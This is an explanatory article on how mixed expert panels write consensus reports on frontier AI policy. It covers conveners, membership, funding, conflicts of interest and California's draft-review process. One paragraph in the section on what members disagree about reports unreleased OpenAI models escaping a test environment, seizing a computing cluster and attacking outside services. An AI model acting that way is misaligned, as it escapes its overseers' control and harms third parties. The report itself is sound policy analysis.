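# Expert-panel reports on frontier AI policy: how people who disagree write them, and whether they change the law

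## What these reports are and what their authors disagree about

A consensus report on frontier AI is a policy document that a group of people publish jointly, although they disagree about how governments should treat the most capable AI models. Since 2024, party leaders in Congress, a governor, think tanks and the United Nations have asked for such reports. The group is usually a mixed panel, whose members differ in party, employer or view of regulation. The convener is the official or organisation that sets up the panel, gives it its question and usually pays for it. Outside reviewers comment on a draft but don't decide its text. If the convener allows it, a member who cannot accept part of the final version may add a signed dissent statement.

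A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take a lot of data and computing power to build and can be used in many different applications. The models that count as frontier change quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1; by the summer of 2026, people in Washington were arguing about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks.

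### Why politicians ask for them

Politicians most readily say that they convene panels because they need to learn. Few legislators can judge whether a test of a model's knowledge of bioweapons is any good, and a panel gives them access to people who can. When a task force of the House of Representatives delivered its report on AI in December 2024, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress now understood the technology better. His statement appears in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), a press release from the office of the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

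They also need terms that both parties can accept. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so a bill that only one party accepts usually fails there. Representatives Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill together in June 2026. They argued that policy on such a transformative technology will last only if both parties write it, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the draft, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

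Politicians do not advertise the two remaining motives, gaining time and sharing blame, so an outsider has to infer them from the dates. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three experts for a report in September 2024, the month in which he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Until the final text appeared on 17 June 2025, he could answer calls for a new law by pointing to work in progress, and he could cite well-known experts in support of anything he signed afterwards. The dates are also consistent with his simply wanting a better bill. Waiting has a drawback in this field, though, because new models appear quickly. In the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), a think-tank commission's report, the co-chairs count about eighteen frontier models that leading laboratories released during the commission's eight months of work.

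No legislature has to follow such a report. A researcher can judge whether one did by matching each recommendation to the clauses of later bills and recording the dates, a method called recommendation tracing.

### Five kinds, by who holds the pen

Legislators write some of these reports themselves. In February 2024 Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the House task force and appointed twelve members each. Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu led it, and it delivered its report on 17 December. Four senators wrote the US Senate roadmap of May 2024. Legislators who write such reports will later vote on the bills, so they have good reason to leave out what their colleagues would reject. Lieu called the House report only a first step.

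An executive can appoint experts instead, as Newsom did. His three appointees, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, led the work, and scholars from their institutions helped write the report. They did not vote on legislation or face re-election, and they took care not to argue for or against any particular bill.

The members of a think-tank commission may not be the people who write its report. Most of the Atlantic Council's commissioners came from companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, but the Atlantic Council's own experts and contributors wrote the chapters between October 2025 and June 2026. A note at the front asks readers not to attribute the findings to any individual commissioner or institution, so a company can be associated with the report without being responsible for any particular statement in it.

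International scientific assessments stay further from policy. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. That choice makes agreement easier to reach but leaves governments with the harder task of deciding on policy.

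Respondents to an expert survey answer separately and don't negotiate a shared text. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in January 2024, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and reported the distribution of their answers. In a Delphi study, the organisers survey experts in repeated rounds, usually anonymously, and give them feedback between rounds. They may set a consensus threshold, the share of the panel that must agree for a statement to be reported as agreed. A policy Delphi uses the same rounds to bring out disagreements and options instead of a single answer.

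| Kind | Convener | Date | Authors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force of legislators | Speaker Johnson and Leader Jeffries | December 2024 | 24 members of the House | Principles and recommendations for Congress |
| Experts appointed by an executive | Governor Newsom | June 2025 | Bommasani and colleagues | Eight principles, no position on any bill |
| Think-tank commission | Atlantic Council | June 2026 | The Council's experts and contributors | Recommendations in six areas |
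| International scientific assessment | United Nations | July 2026 | Panel of 40 | Findings in seven areas, no recommendations |
| Expert survey | AI Impacts, a research group | January 2024 | Grace and colleagues | Answers from 2,778 researchers |

### What the members disagree about

Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how likely severe harm is. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of the risks on an international report by 96 experts, which sorted the risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, biased outputs and violations of privacy were already well documented. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control (models acting harmfully without a human directing them) was growing but unclear. Experts interpreted it so differently that some thought these dangers were decades away and others thought they were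 months away.

The evidence on hacking has since become much firmer. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described how unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment in July, taken over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. In September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that incidents with rogue agents had removed the lingering doubts. President Trump still called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax that month, but he was addressing a different question from the senators, who were writing about damage to computer networks.

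The question of how dangerous AI is includes several smaller questions, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) separates two of them on a chart. One axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society. The other shows how seriously they take bottlenecks, meaning how slowly people, organisations and regulators change. People who score high on power and low on bottlenecks expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They include many AI chief executives and, surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics, who conclude that slowing the technology is the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

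The three authors take both power and bottlenecks seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand failures and attacks, the most neglected defence. In medicine, for example, one camp expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon and the other replies that clinical trials take years, while Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make the trials faster. The chart is partisan, since it announces their new research organisation and few people would accept the label of determinist. But it helps explain why two panel members can agree on how good the models will get and still want opposite policies.

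Governments have to decide whether to act before anyone has observed the harm. The international report that Bommasani and colleagues relied on calls this the "evidence dilemma", because early measures may prove useless and late ones may come too late. Their California report counts prediction and historical comparison as evidence, noting that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because physicists understood the bomb, whereas the science of testing AI models is, by the report's own account, immature. Sceptics may find it easier to accept the report's advice to look at marginal risk, meaning what a model adds to the dangers that search engines and other older tools already pose.

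IFP offers a way round the dilemma for one contested case, AI that automates AI research. Much of the disagreement there comes from different predictions, so IFP proposes setting thresholds in advance. If automation crosses a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. A sceptic who expects nobody ever to cross the threshold gives up little by agreeing, and a worried colleague gets a response that is ready when needed. The two still have to settle a smaller disagreement about where the threshold lies and who measures it.

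People divide along different lines over open models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. Open release tends to help innovation, competition, privacy and research, but it also makes misuse easier. The main issue is control over a model after its release. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) recounts how, on 12 June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. No government could withdraw a model whose weights were already on thousands of private computers. But this is an argument against open release only if restriction can work. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available and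 look for defences that do not depend on keeping them scarce. IFP places more emphasis on protecting American models' weights from theft and stopping foreign companies from copying the models' abilities.

Then there is the choice between voluntary and binding duties. Three duties come up in nearly every proposal:

- A transparency requirement is a legal duty on AI developers to publish or report specified information. Usually this means a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and handles catastrophic risks, and a model card, which describes what a particular model can do and how it fared in safety tests.
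- Incident reporting is a duty or a channel for telling the government about harmful or dangerous events involving AI, such as the theft of a model's weights. Bommasani and colleagues call it adverse event reporting. Its designers have to settle which events count, what a report must contain, who must file one and who receives it.
- Third-party evaluation is testing or auditing of a model or its developer by an outside body. The line between outside and inside can blur: under a new Illinois law developers pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects this to reward the lenient ones.

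The Trump administration has taken both voluntary and mandatory approaches. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The decision on Fable 5 ten days later left Anthropic no choice. Hawley and Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems because they think industry-led evaluations are not enough. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November elections, wants Congress to pass legislation but favours light-touch rules, and warns that anything stricter would have to survive a presidential veto.

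The last disagreement is over which government should make the rules. A federal law pre-empts state laws when it overrides them. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would pre-empt, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and would impose federal transparency, reporting and auditing duties in their place. Supporters want one set of rules for the country, and Bullock adds that federal agencies have far more capacity than any state to run a technical auditing scheme. He would accept a law that only replaced state safety laws with federal ones, but he objects that courts would probably read the draft's wording more broadly and strike down other state laws too. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, says in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a national standard should protect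 at least as much as it pre-empts.

### Parties and companies

A convener who balanced a panel by party alone would miss most of this disagreement. Republicans are split on severe harm. Hawley works with Blumenthal, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, has joined Lieu on a bill requiring a "kill switch" that a human can operate. The opposing side includes Trump and Johnson, who said in September that Congress should not smother American innovation.

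Disagreement over pre-emption also crosses party lines. More than 200 state lawmakers of both parties, from 42 states, signed a letter against it, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Trahan, a Democrat, accepted it in exchange for federal rules, and an advocacy group ran advertisements in her home state urging her to change her mind. Party still matters, though. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* mentions attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia who resisted an earlier federal attempt at pre-emption, and only two of them were Republicans.

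The companies do not form a bloc either. The technology industry welcomed Trump's order against state AI laws, but groups representing industry joined civil society and labour in opposing the Obernolte–Trahan draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework two days before that draft appeared, and Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes through it provision by provision. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would support managing the pace.

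A company leader's public statements are a poor guide to what the company will disclose. Elon Musk often warns that superintelligence could threaten human existence. But Bullock notes that Musk's company xAI complies with California's transparency law by publishing only a cursory, general safety framework, while its competitors typically publish much more.

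## Choosing who convenes, writes and reviews

Most of the choices that shape a consensus report come before the first draft. The convener finds the money, words the question and picks the members, then decides who will write the text and who will endorse it by name. The Atlantic Council, Governor Newsom and the leaders of the House made these choices very differently.

| | Atlantic Council commission | California group | House task force |
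|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 2 co-chairs, plus 4 honorary co-chairs from Congress | 3 co-leads from two universities and a think tank | A chair and a co-chair, both legislators |
| Others taking part | 19 commissioners | 20 scholars | 22 legislators |
| From technology companies | 13 of the 19 commissioners | None by listed affiliation | None |
| Party balance | 2 Republicans and 2 Democrats, all honorary | Not part of the design | 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats |
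| Main drafters | Council staff and contributors | 2 lead writers and a group of 13 | Members and their staff |
| Who answers for the text | No individual commissioner | The scholars, but not their institutions | The members |

### The convener and the money

A panel requested by a governor or a Speaker starts with a reader who can act on its advice. It also works for a politician who has a record to defend, as Newsom did after he vetoed SB 1047. A think tank can start a commission without anyone's permission, but it has to raise the money itself.

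Some of the Atlantic Council's money comes from companies whose employees sat on its commission. Its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services among donors of $500,000 to $999,999 and Google among those of $250,000 to $499,999. Meta, Microsoft and the data company Snowflake each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and the chipmaker NVIDIA gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Together, these six of the thirteen technology companies with a commissioner gave at least $1.1 million. Accenture, whose federal business one co-chair runs, gave at least $250,000. Paladin Capital Group, the investment firm behind the other co-chair's institute, gave at least $100,000.

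These gifts went to the Council as a whole, which covers many subjects besides AI, and nothing in the list ties any of them to the commission. The US Departments of Defense and State each gave $1 million or more. Under the Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy*, donors must accept that the Council controls the content and conclusions of anything they sponsor. That rule addresses donors who demand changes, but it does less to stop staff who hope for another gift from avoiding what they guess the donor would dislike. There is no evidence that this happened here, but the policy would not reveal it if it had.

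### The question

Panel members debate the question the convener gives them, so its wording settles some disputes in advance. In the announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), Johnson and Jeffries asked the task force how Congress could keep America ahead in AI innovation "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate". That wording makes leadership the goal and safeguards something to consider. The task force's two chairs gave safeguards more weight. Obernolte promised a report on how Congress should protect consumers as well as encourage investment, and Lieu said the question was how to make AI benefit society instead of harming it.

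The Atlantic Council (2025) left its members less room. It launched the commission to keep the United States in the lead, and Senator Todd Young, an honorary co-chair, said this ultimately meant beating China in the technological race. The Council also fixed six subjects at the start: innovation, supply chains, energy, talent, alliances, and a sixth that combined government oversight of AI with the government's own use of it. Anyone who thinks the race is itself the main danger would have had to reject the commission's goal. A convener in a hurry may see that as an advantage, since people who share a goal agree faster on the means.

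Newsom asked for help with the deployment, use and governance of generative AI, including guardrails to minimise material risks. Bommasani and colleagues chose to concentrate on frontier models and leave out AI's effects on work and the environmental impact of data centres, as they state on the opening pages. A narrower question suits a small group with nine months to finish. But they also cite a 2023 survey in which Californians worried about jobs and the economy, and the report contains little about either.

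### The members

Thirteen of the Atlantic Council's nineteen commissioners worked for technology companies, if Siemens counts as one. Three more came from the Council: its president, a board member and the commission's executive director. The other three were a lawyer, a consultant and the head of the Mozilla Foundation. No commissioner is listed with a university affiliation, although the Council describes a gathering of senior leaders from government, industry and academia in its final report.

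The commissioners' jobs matter as well as their employers. Six of the thirteen, from AMD, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Siemens, work in public policy, government affairs or external affairs. Two others, from Amazon Web Services and the software company Atlassian, work in the parts of their companies that serve governments. Such people are useful to a convener because they know what their employers would accept, and a company that helped shape a recommendation has less reason to lobby against it later. But their job is to represent the company to governments, so it is hard to imagine them agreeing to a rule that the company opposes. An engineer who runs safety tests could probably tell a panel more about what a testing rule would involve.

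Company employees can hold a majority of a commission's seats and still disagree on policy. A chipmaker such as NVIDIA and a model developer such as Anthropic want different export rules, and some of the other companies sell networking equipment or business software. But their interests are very similar on energy supply and federal research funding, which took up much of the commission's agenda.

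Newsom drew his panel from two universities and a think tank. His three co-leads were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. They brought in twenty scholars from their own institutions. Fourteen of the 23 listed authors give Stanford as their affiliation. A group like this can read the technical literature for itself. The author list gives only university and think-tank affiliations, but Li had co-founded the AI company World Labs in 2024 and was its chief executive, and Percy Liang, a senior adviser on the report, had co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for AI models. The group was weak in practical politics, since nobody on the list had to find the votes for a bill.

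The House task force had the opposite strengths. Johnson and Jeffries drew its members from the committees that would handle AI bills. It had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, although Republicans held the House majority, so neither party could outvote the other. Seven of the 24 members represented districts in California, where much of the industry is based, so the task force was balanced by party but not by region. Every member was a legislator, so all outside knowledge had to come from witnesses and written submissions. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi describe some of this consultation in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (2025). One member, Ami Bera, issued his own request for information from healthcare organisations.

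### Who writes, who comments and who signs

Panels rarely write their own reports. The House report has 273 pages in fifteen sections, and at its delivery Lieu thanked the staff for their work in creating it, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries. Busy members can correct a draft but will seldom rewrite one, so whoever writes the first version decides which problems the panel discusses and in what order. Staff can give a long report a single voice and finish it on time, but the members may then feel little attachment to it.

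The Atlantic Council at least names who was responsible for each chapter. Coley Felt and Ryan Pan, for example, wrote the one on governance. Graham Brookie, the executive director, was a commissioner, an editor, a co-author of three chapters and a signatory of the co-chairs' opening note, so at the top there was little separation between the commission and the staff who wrote for it. In California, the two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, worked with a group whose members drafted, edited and analyzed feedback to varying degrees.

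Other people are named in a report without writing any of it. The Atlantic Council credits its four honorary co-chairs from Congress with guidance, but none of them is listed as a chapter author. An honorary role suits a politician who wants to follow the work without having to defend every sentence. Outside reviewers have even less control over the text. A list of reviewers shows only who read a draft, but readers often assume that the people on it agreed with the report.

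A convener also has to settle what a member's name on the final version means. The convener can ask members to sign for their employers, to sign as individuals or not to sign at all.

A signature on behalf of an employer is the most valuable kind, because it commits an organisation that may later have to comply. But it also involves the employer's lawyers, and the text tends to shrink to what the most cautious organisation will accept. People who sign as individuals can make concessions more freely. The Californian scholars contributed as individuals, and their report lists their institutions for identification only, so Stanford could have opposed the recommendations without contradicting itself.

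The Atlantic Council did not ask for endorsements. Its co-chairs write that they found consensus, but the disclaimer at the front of the report still applies, and the web page *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence* extends it to the commission's public events. The Council also takes no positions as an organisation and treats its publications as the views of their authors. So only the two people who wrote the governance chapter certainly agree with it. The chapter may still give good advice, but it is very weak evidence that Google, Meta and Anthropic agree on how to govern AI.

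### Rules for official commissions

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the president or federal agencies to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in the functions they have to perform. The act did not apply to any of the three panels, because the Atlantic Council is private, the California group advised a state governor and the House task force advised its own chamber. The act also does not define "fairly balanced". Balancing a panel by party, by employer or by view of regulation could produce three quite different panels.

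Congress can also write separate rules for each commission. The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds, would set up a commission on AI's economic effects. Representatives Obernolte and Sara Jacobs, both former members of the House task force, introduced a companion bill a month later, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission would focus on jobs and growth more than the safety of frontier models, but the Senate bill sets out in detail what other conveners leave vague.

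The Senate majority leader and the Speaker would appoint three members each, and the two minority leaders two each. Each leader's appointees would have to include one sitting legislator from a relevant committee. The other six members would be outsiders with national reputations in AI, education, retraining or taxation. The deputy secretaries of Education, Labor, Commerce and the Treasury would take part without a vote.

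If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would appoint six of the ten voting members. The commission could adopt a text by simple majority of those present and voting, so those six could pass what the bill calls "consensus" recommendations over the objections of the other four. If each party controlled one chamber, the split would be five to five. The minority's main protection is the co-chairs, who must come from different parties and chambers. They call the meetings, appoint the staff and sign the subpoenas.

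The bill's conflict-of-interest rule bars leaders from appointing anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Read literally, this would exclude all thirteen company employees on the Atlantic Council's commission and many independent researchers who own shares in AI companies or consult for them. A loose reading would exclude hardly anyone, and the bill doesn't specify which reading applies. The Treasury would provide $5.25 million. The commission could not take gifts of money but could accept services and property, so a company might still lend it software or computing power.

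The early deadlines are tight. Leaders would have 45 days to appoint the members, who would have to meet within 60 days of the bill becoming law. An interim report would be due within seven months and a final one within thirteen. The interim report would have to estimate changes in employment after five and ten years for each industry in the most detailed federal classification, which has about a thousand categories, and state how confident the commission is. Few consensus reports commit their members to forecasts that can be checked later. Ten part-time members may struggle to produce so many in seven months, especially as the bill also gives them topics ranging from driverless vehicles to the electricity supply. After the final report, four cabinet secretaries would each have 60 days to send Congress an assessment of it, so the administration could not simply ignore it.

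The bill exempts the commission from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including its requirement of fair balance. It also exempts the commission's records from the Freedom of Information Act. Commissioners might negotiate more frankly if nobody could request their emails, but outsiders would find it harder to learn who had argued for what.

Obernolte chaired the House task force, served as an honorary co-chair of the Atlantic Council's commission, released the June 2026 draft bill with Trahan and now sponsors the House version of this one. Someone in those roles can help turn a report's recommendations into legislation. The overlap also weakens the argument, often made by advocates, that several panels reached the same conclusion independently.

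### Whether membership changes the verdict

Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine, where panels rate treatments one at a time and record their votes. RAND, an American research organisation, has a standard method for panels that judge when a treatment is appropriate. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, the method uses nine experts, five from universities and four from clinical practice, with enough specialties represented that no specialty dominates.

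RAND has also tried a panel without that mixture. *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992) reports the ratings of a panel made up entirely of chiropractors, who perform the treatment. Ian Coulter and colleagues later compared these ratings with those of a mixed panel and found that the chiropractors were more likely to call manipulation appropriate. This could be because chiropractors have a professional interest in the treatment or because they see more of the patients it helps, and the ratings alone can't show which.

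Outside experts on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vote on questions about new drugs, and many have had financial ties to drug companies. According to a newspaper investigation cited in a paper on the website of the consumer group Public Citizen, at least one voting member had a conflict of interest at 92% of the meetings held between January 1998 and June 2000.

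The effect of these ties on votes seems small and depends on the kind of tie. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) compared the votes and declared interests of 1,379 committee members. Members with ties to only one company tended to vote in its favour, but members with ties to several showed no such bias, according to a press release from the journal, The Milbank Quarterly. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, but under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, explained the votes better than financial ties did.

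Even where a bias exists, it may not change the result. In 2006 Peter Lurie and colleagues recalculated the votes at 76 FDA meetings on particular products, leaving out members with conflicts of interest, and found that every outcome stayed the same.

A much smaller study of a Japanese panel on gout treatment had a similarly surprising result. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* separates the votes of 18 members without financial conflicts from those of eight members with them. On one question, 94% of the members without conflicts and 88% of those with conflicts favoured drug treatment. On another, three of the eight members with conflicts voted for the firmest recommendation against drugs, compared with two of the other 18. One changed vote in the group of eight would move its result by 12.5 percentage points, so the study can rule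 out only a very large bias.

These findings don't apply directly to AI policy. An FDA committee votes on a named product from a known company, so researchers can compare each member's vote with that member's interests. A policy panel negotiates a text, and a member can have the most influence by keeping a proposal out of the draft, which leaves no trace. Company ties were also weaker among many of the FDA's experts, who had consulting fees or research grants but kept their main jobs elsewhere, than among the Atlantic Council commissioners who worked for companies and depended on them for their salaries.

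The reassuring result about multiple ties may not carry over to AI panels. An expert with links to two rival drug makers has interests that partly cancel out, because approval of one company's drug can hurt the other's sales. A licensing rule for frontier models would affect every developer, so an expert who had advised five of them would have more reason to dislike it than one who had advised a single developer.

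Still, the drug studies don't give a good reason to ban company employees from AI panels. Employees know things about unreleased models and internal testing that outsiders cannot find out, and expertise mattered more than money in the FDA votes. Lurie's recalculation suggests keeping them in a minority, so that panels can use their knowledge without letting their votes decide the outcome.

### Signs of a badly composed panel

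A majority from one interest is the easiest fault to detect, because anyone can count the names on a membership list. Some medical researchers set limits before they invite anybody. For *A minimum data set*, a project on a disease of the spinal cord in the neck, the organisers agreed that surgeons would make up no more than half of the final panel, at least half the members would come from outside the steering committee, and at least one in five would have lived with the disease. Technology companies supplied 68% of the Atlantic Council's commission, so it would have failed a similar limit on them. California's author list was 61% from Stanford and might have failed a limit on institutions.

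A missing camp is harder to spot. One way to find it is to list the main positions in the dispute first, then put a name beside each. The Atlantic Council's list of commissioners includes no trade union and no group that campaigns for slower AI development. It also lacks OpenAI, so industry representation was incomplete too. A camp may also be missing if everyone in a report agrees on the goal and the report treats opposition only as something better communication can overcome.

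Reviewers from the authors' own institutions provide a weaker check than the same number of outsiders would. Eleven of the 24 people who reviewed California's draft worked at Berkeley or Stanford, which readers could work out because the group published its reviewers' names and affiliations. Colleagues have often read the same papers as the authors, and some will need the authors' goodwill for years afterwards. They can still be harsh critics, and Berkeley is large enough to include most opinions about AI.

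A convener that publishes its donors can still have undisclosed funding. Seven anonymous donors each gave the Atlantic Council $50,000 or more in 2025, for a total of at least $1.85 million. The Atlantic Council generally refuses anonymous gifts but makes exceptions for individuals. The money may have nothing to do with AI, but outsiders have no way to check.

Industry money can also reach a panel indirectly, through the members who are supposed to balance the industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, identified the advocacy groups in which patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees were active, then searched the groups' annual reports and websites for drug-company donors. At 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that drug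 companies funded. At 11% of the meetings, the funding came from the maker of the drug under review. The study did not test whether the funding changed any votes. It probably understates how common the ties were, because the researchers counted a group as unfunded when they found no donors.

Many of these ties were not mentioned at the meetings. Only about 2% of the FDA's disclosure form covers such involvements, and it has no explicit question about organisations. An AI panel that reserves seats for civil society could easily repeat the mistake, since a member who receives no money from AI companies may work for a charity funded by one. The convener has to ask members both who pays them and who funds their organisations.

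## Circulating a draft and answering the criticism

A panel can publish its report as soon as its members accept it, or it can first circulate a draft and ask others to look for mistakes. A convener who circulates a draft has to decide who sees it, whether the authors must answer the comments, and how much of the exchange to publish. California's group consulted chosen experts first, then everyone else. Several commenters published their comments, so outsiders can follow a few requests from submission to final wording.

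### Two rounds of review in California

After Newsom's request in September 2024, the group reviewed its draft internally and sent the body of it to outside reviewers. It published the draft on 18 March 2025, and the governor's office welcomed it as work on "workable guardrails" in a press release, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025). Anyone could comment through an online form until 8 April. The final report followed on 17 June, ten weeks after the deadline.

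The 24 named reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security. None was listed under an AI company, but some had held positions in the industry. Miles Brundage, one of two reviewers with no listed affiliation, had worked at OpenAI until October 2024. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, and Ion Stoica, listed under Berkeley, had co-founded the data and AI company Databricks. Eleven reviewers came from Berkeley and Stanford and four from Harvard, where one of the report's senior advisers also worked, so fifteen of the 24 shared an institution with at least one author.

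Companies took no part in the expert round, and one that disliked the draft could formally object only through the same online form as everyone else. This protected the authors from some pressure from companies, but it also meant that the people who run safety tests at the leading laboratories saw the text only after it was public, when changing it would be more embarrassing.

A public draft also has effects before anyone corrects it. Ten days after the draft came out, Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) noted that State Senator Scott Wiener wanted to shape his new bill, SB 53, around it. The California Senate passed a version of the bill on 28 May (according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington), three weeks before the final report came out.

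### What the form asked and who answered

The form required only an email address. Respondents could add their name, employer and sector, and could answer any of five questions about what they found valuable in the draft, what would affect California's path in AI governance, where scientists struggled to agree, how frontier AI could benefit Californians, and which publications the group should read. The second question invited comments on particular sections. None asked which recommendation respondents opposed or what wording they would accept instead, so the most useful critics had to volunteer that.

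The group promised not to publish or attribute individual responses. Such a promise can bring in people who would otherwise stay silent, like employees who disagree with their company's position. But the form had a box for requesting email updates and none for agreeing to publication, so the promise also covered trade associations and advocacy groups, many of which publish their comments anyway.

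More than 60 submissions arrived. Bommasani and colleagues report that academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them, which is a reasonable balance for a technical document with a three-week deadline. The Office of Governor Newsom (2025) credited the report with "robust public participation". That description is harder to accept, because California has about 39 million residents and nearly all the comments came from people who work on technology policy or study it.

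Some of the known commenters wanted different things. The Greenlining Institute (2025), which works for communities of colour, and ACT | The App Association (2025), which represents small software businesses, both wrote to the three co-leads on the last day. The AI Alliance, an association founded by IBM and Meta, argued for open models in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. Anthropic publicly welcomed the emphasis on transparency and said that California could act in a "light-touch way". According to Bloomberg Law, advocates of strict safety rules disagreed among themselves. Some supported the proposed outside audits, while other critics of the industry wanted tougher rules on compliance.

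### What they objected to and what the authors did

The final report summarizes the feedback in four parts: requests for clarification, criticism of each main section, topics outside the group's remit and changes to the text. Much of the criticism concerned history. The draft had compared AI with tobacco and fossil fuels, two industries that hid what they knew about their products' dangers. Some commenters replied that AI companies already publish safety reports, test their own models and release model weights, so they are more cooperative than cigarette makers ever were.

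Commenters also disagreed with each other about compute thresholds, which apply a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Everyone who commented on the thresholds accepted that they have serious flaws, but some called them necessary. Others wanted the authors to dismiss them more firmly, because the amount of computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how people will use it.

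| Objection or request | What the final report did |
|---|---|
| AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies were | Kept both cases, with a statement that AI companies' motives may differ |
| Say more about protecting whistleblowers | Added material on people who are not employees, such as contractors |
| Define "adverse event" precisely | Gave no fixed definition, but put more weight on starting with a narrow one |
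| Defend compute thresholds, or reject them | Criticised reliance on computing power alone more strongly |
| Address the benefits and risks of open models | Treated their governance as outside the remit, but said more about how openness helps transparency |
| California lacks the expertise to regulate AI | Treated this as outside the remit, but suggested using federal technical expertise |
| Cover jobs, training and education | Left them out |

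The group deserves credit for printing criticism that it rejected, which few panels do. But Bommasani and colleagues write only that they hold different views on "many of these critiques", without saying which ones or why. They also say only that "some", "several" or "many" commenters made each point. With about 60 submissions, "many" could mean ten people or fifty. The summary omits supportive comments for brevity, so readers cannot compare how many people liked a passage with how many wanted to change it.

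The final report attributes its revisions jointly to feedback, further review and the pace of change in AI. Occasionally the dates show which of these prompted a change. The introduction cites the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after the comment form had closed. That addition must have been prompted by news from the laboratories rather than by a comment submitted on time.

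### Following particular comments

The easiest change to trace concerns free speech. In its comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil-liberties group, noted that the draft had weighed transparency rules against privacy, security, trade secrets and innovation. The draft had also considered "transparency washing", in which companies disclose things without becoming more accountable. CDT wanted the First Amendment added to these considerations. A law that makes a company publish a statement can count as compelled speech, and courts had recently questioned some of California's transparency laws on that ground. CDT linked to a guide it had published in February 2025 on writing such laws so that they hold up in court.

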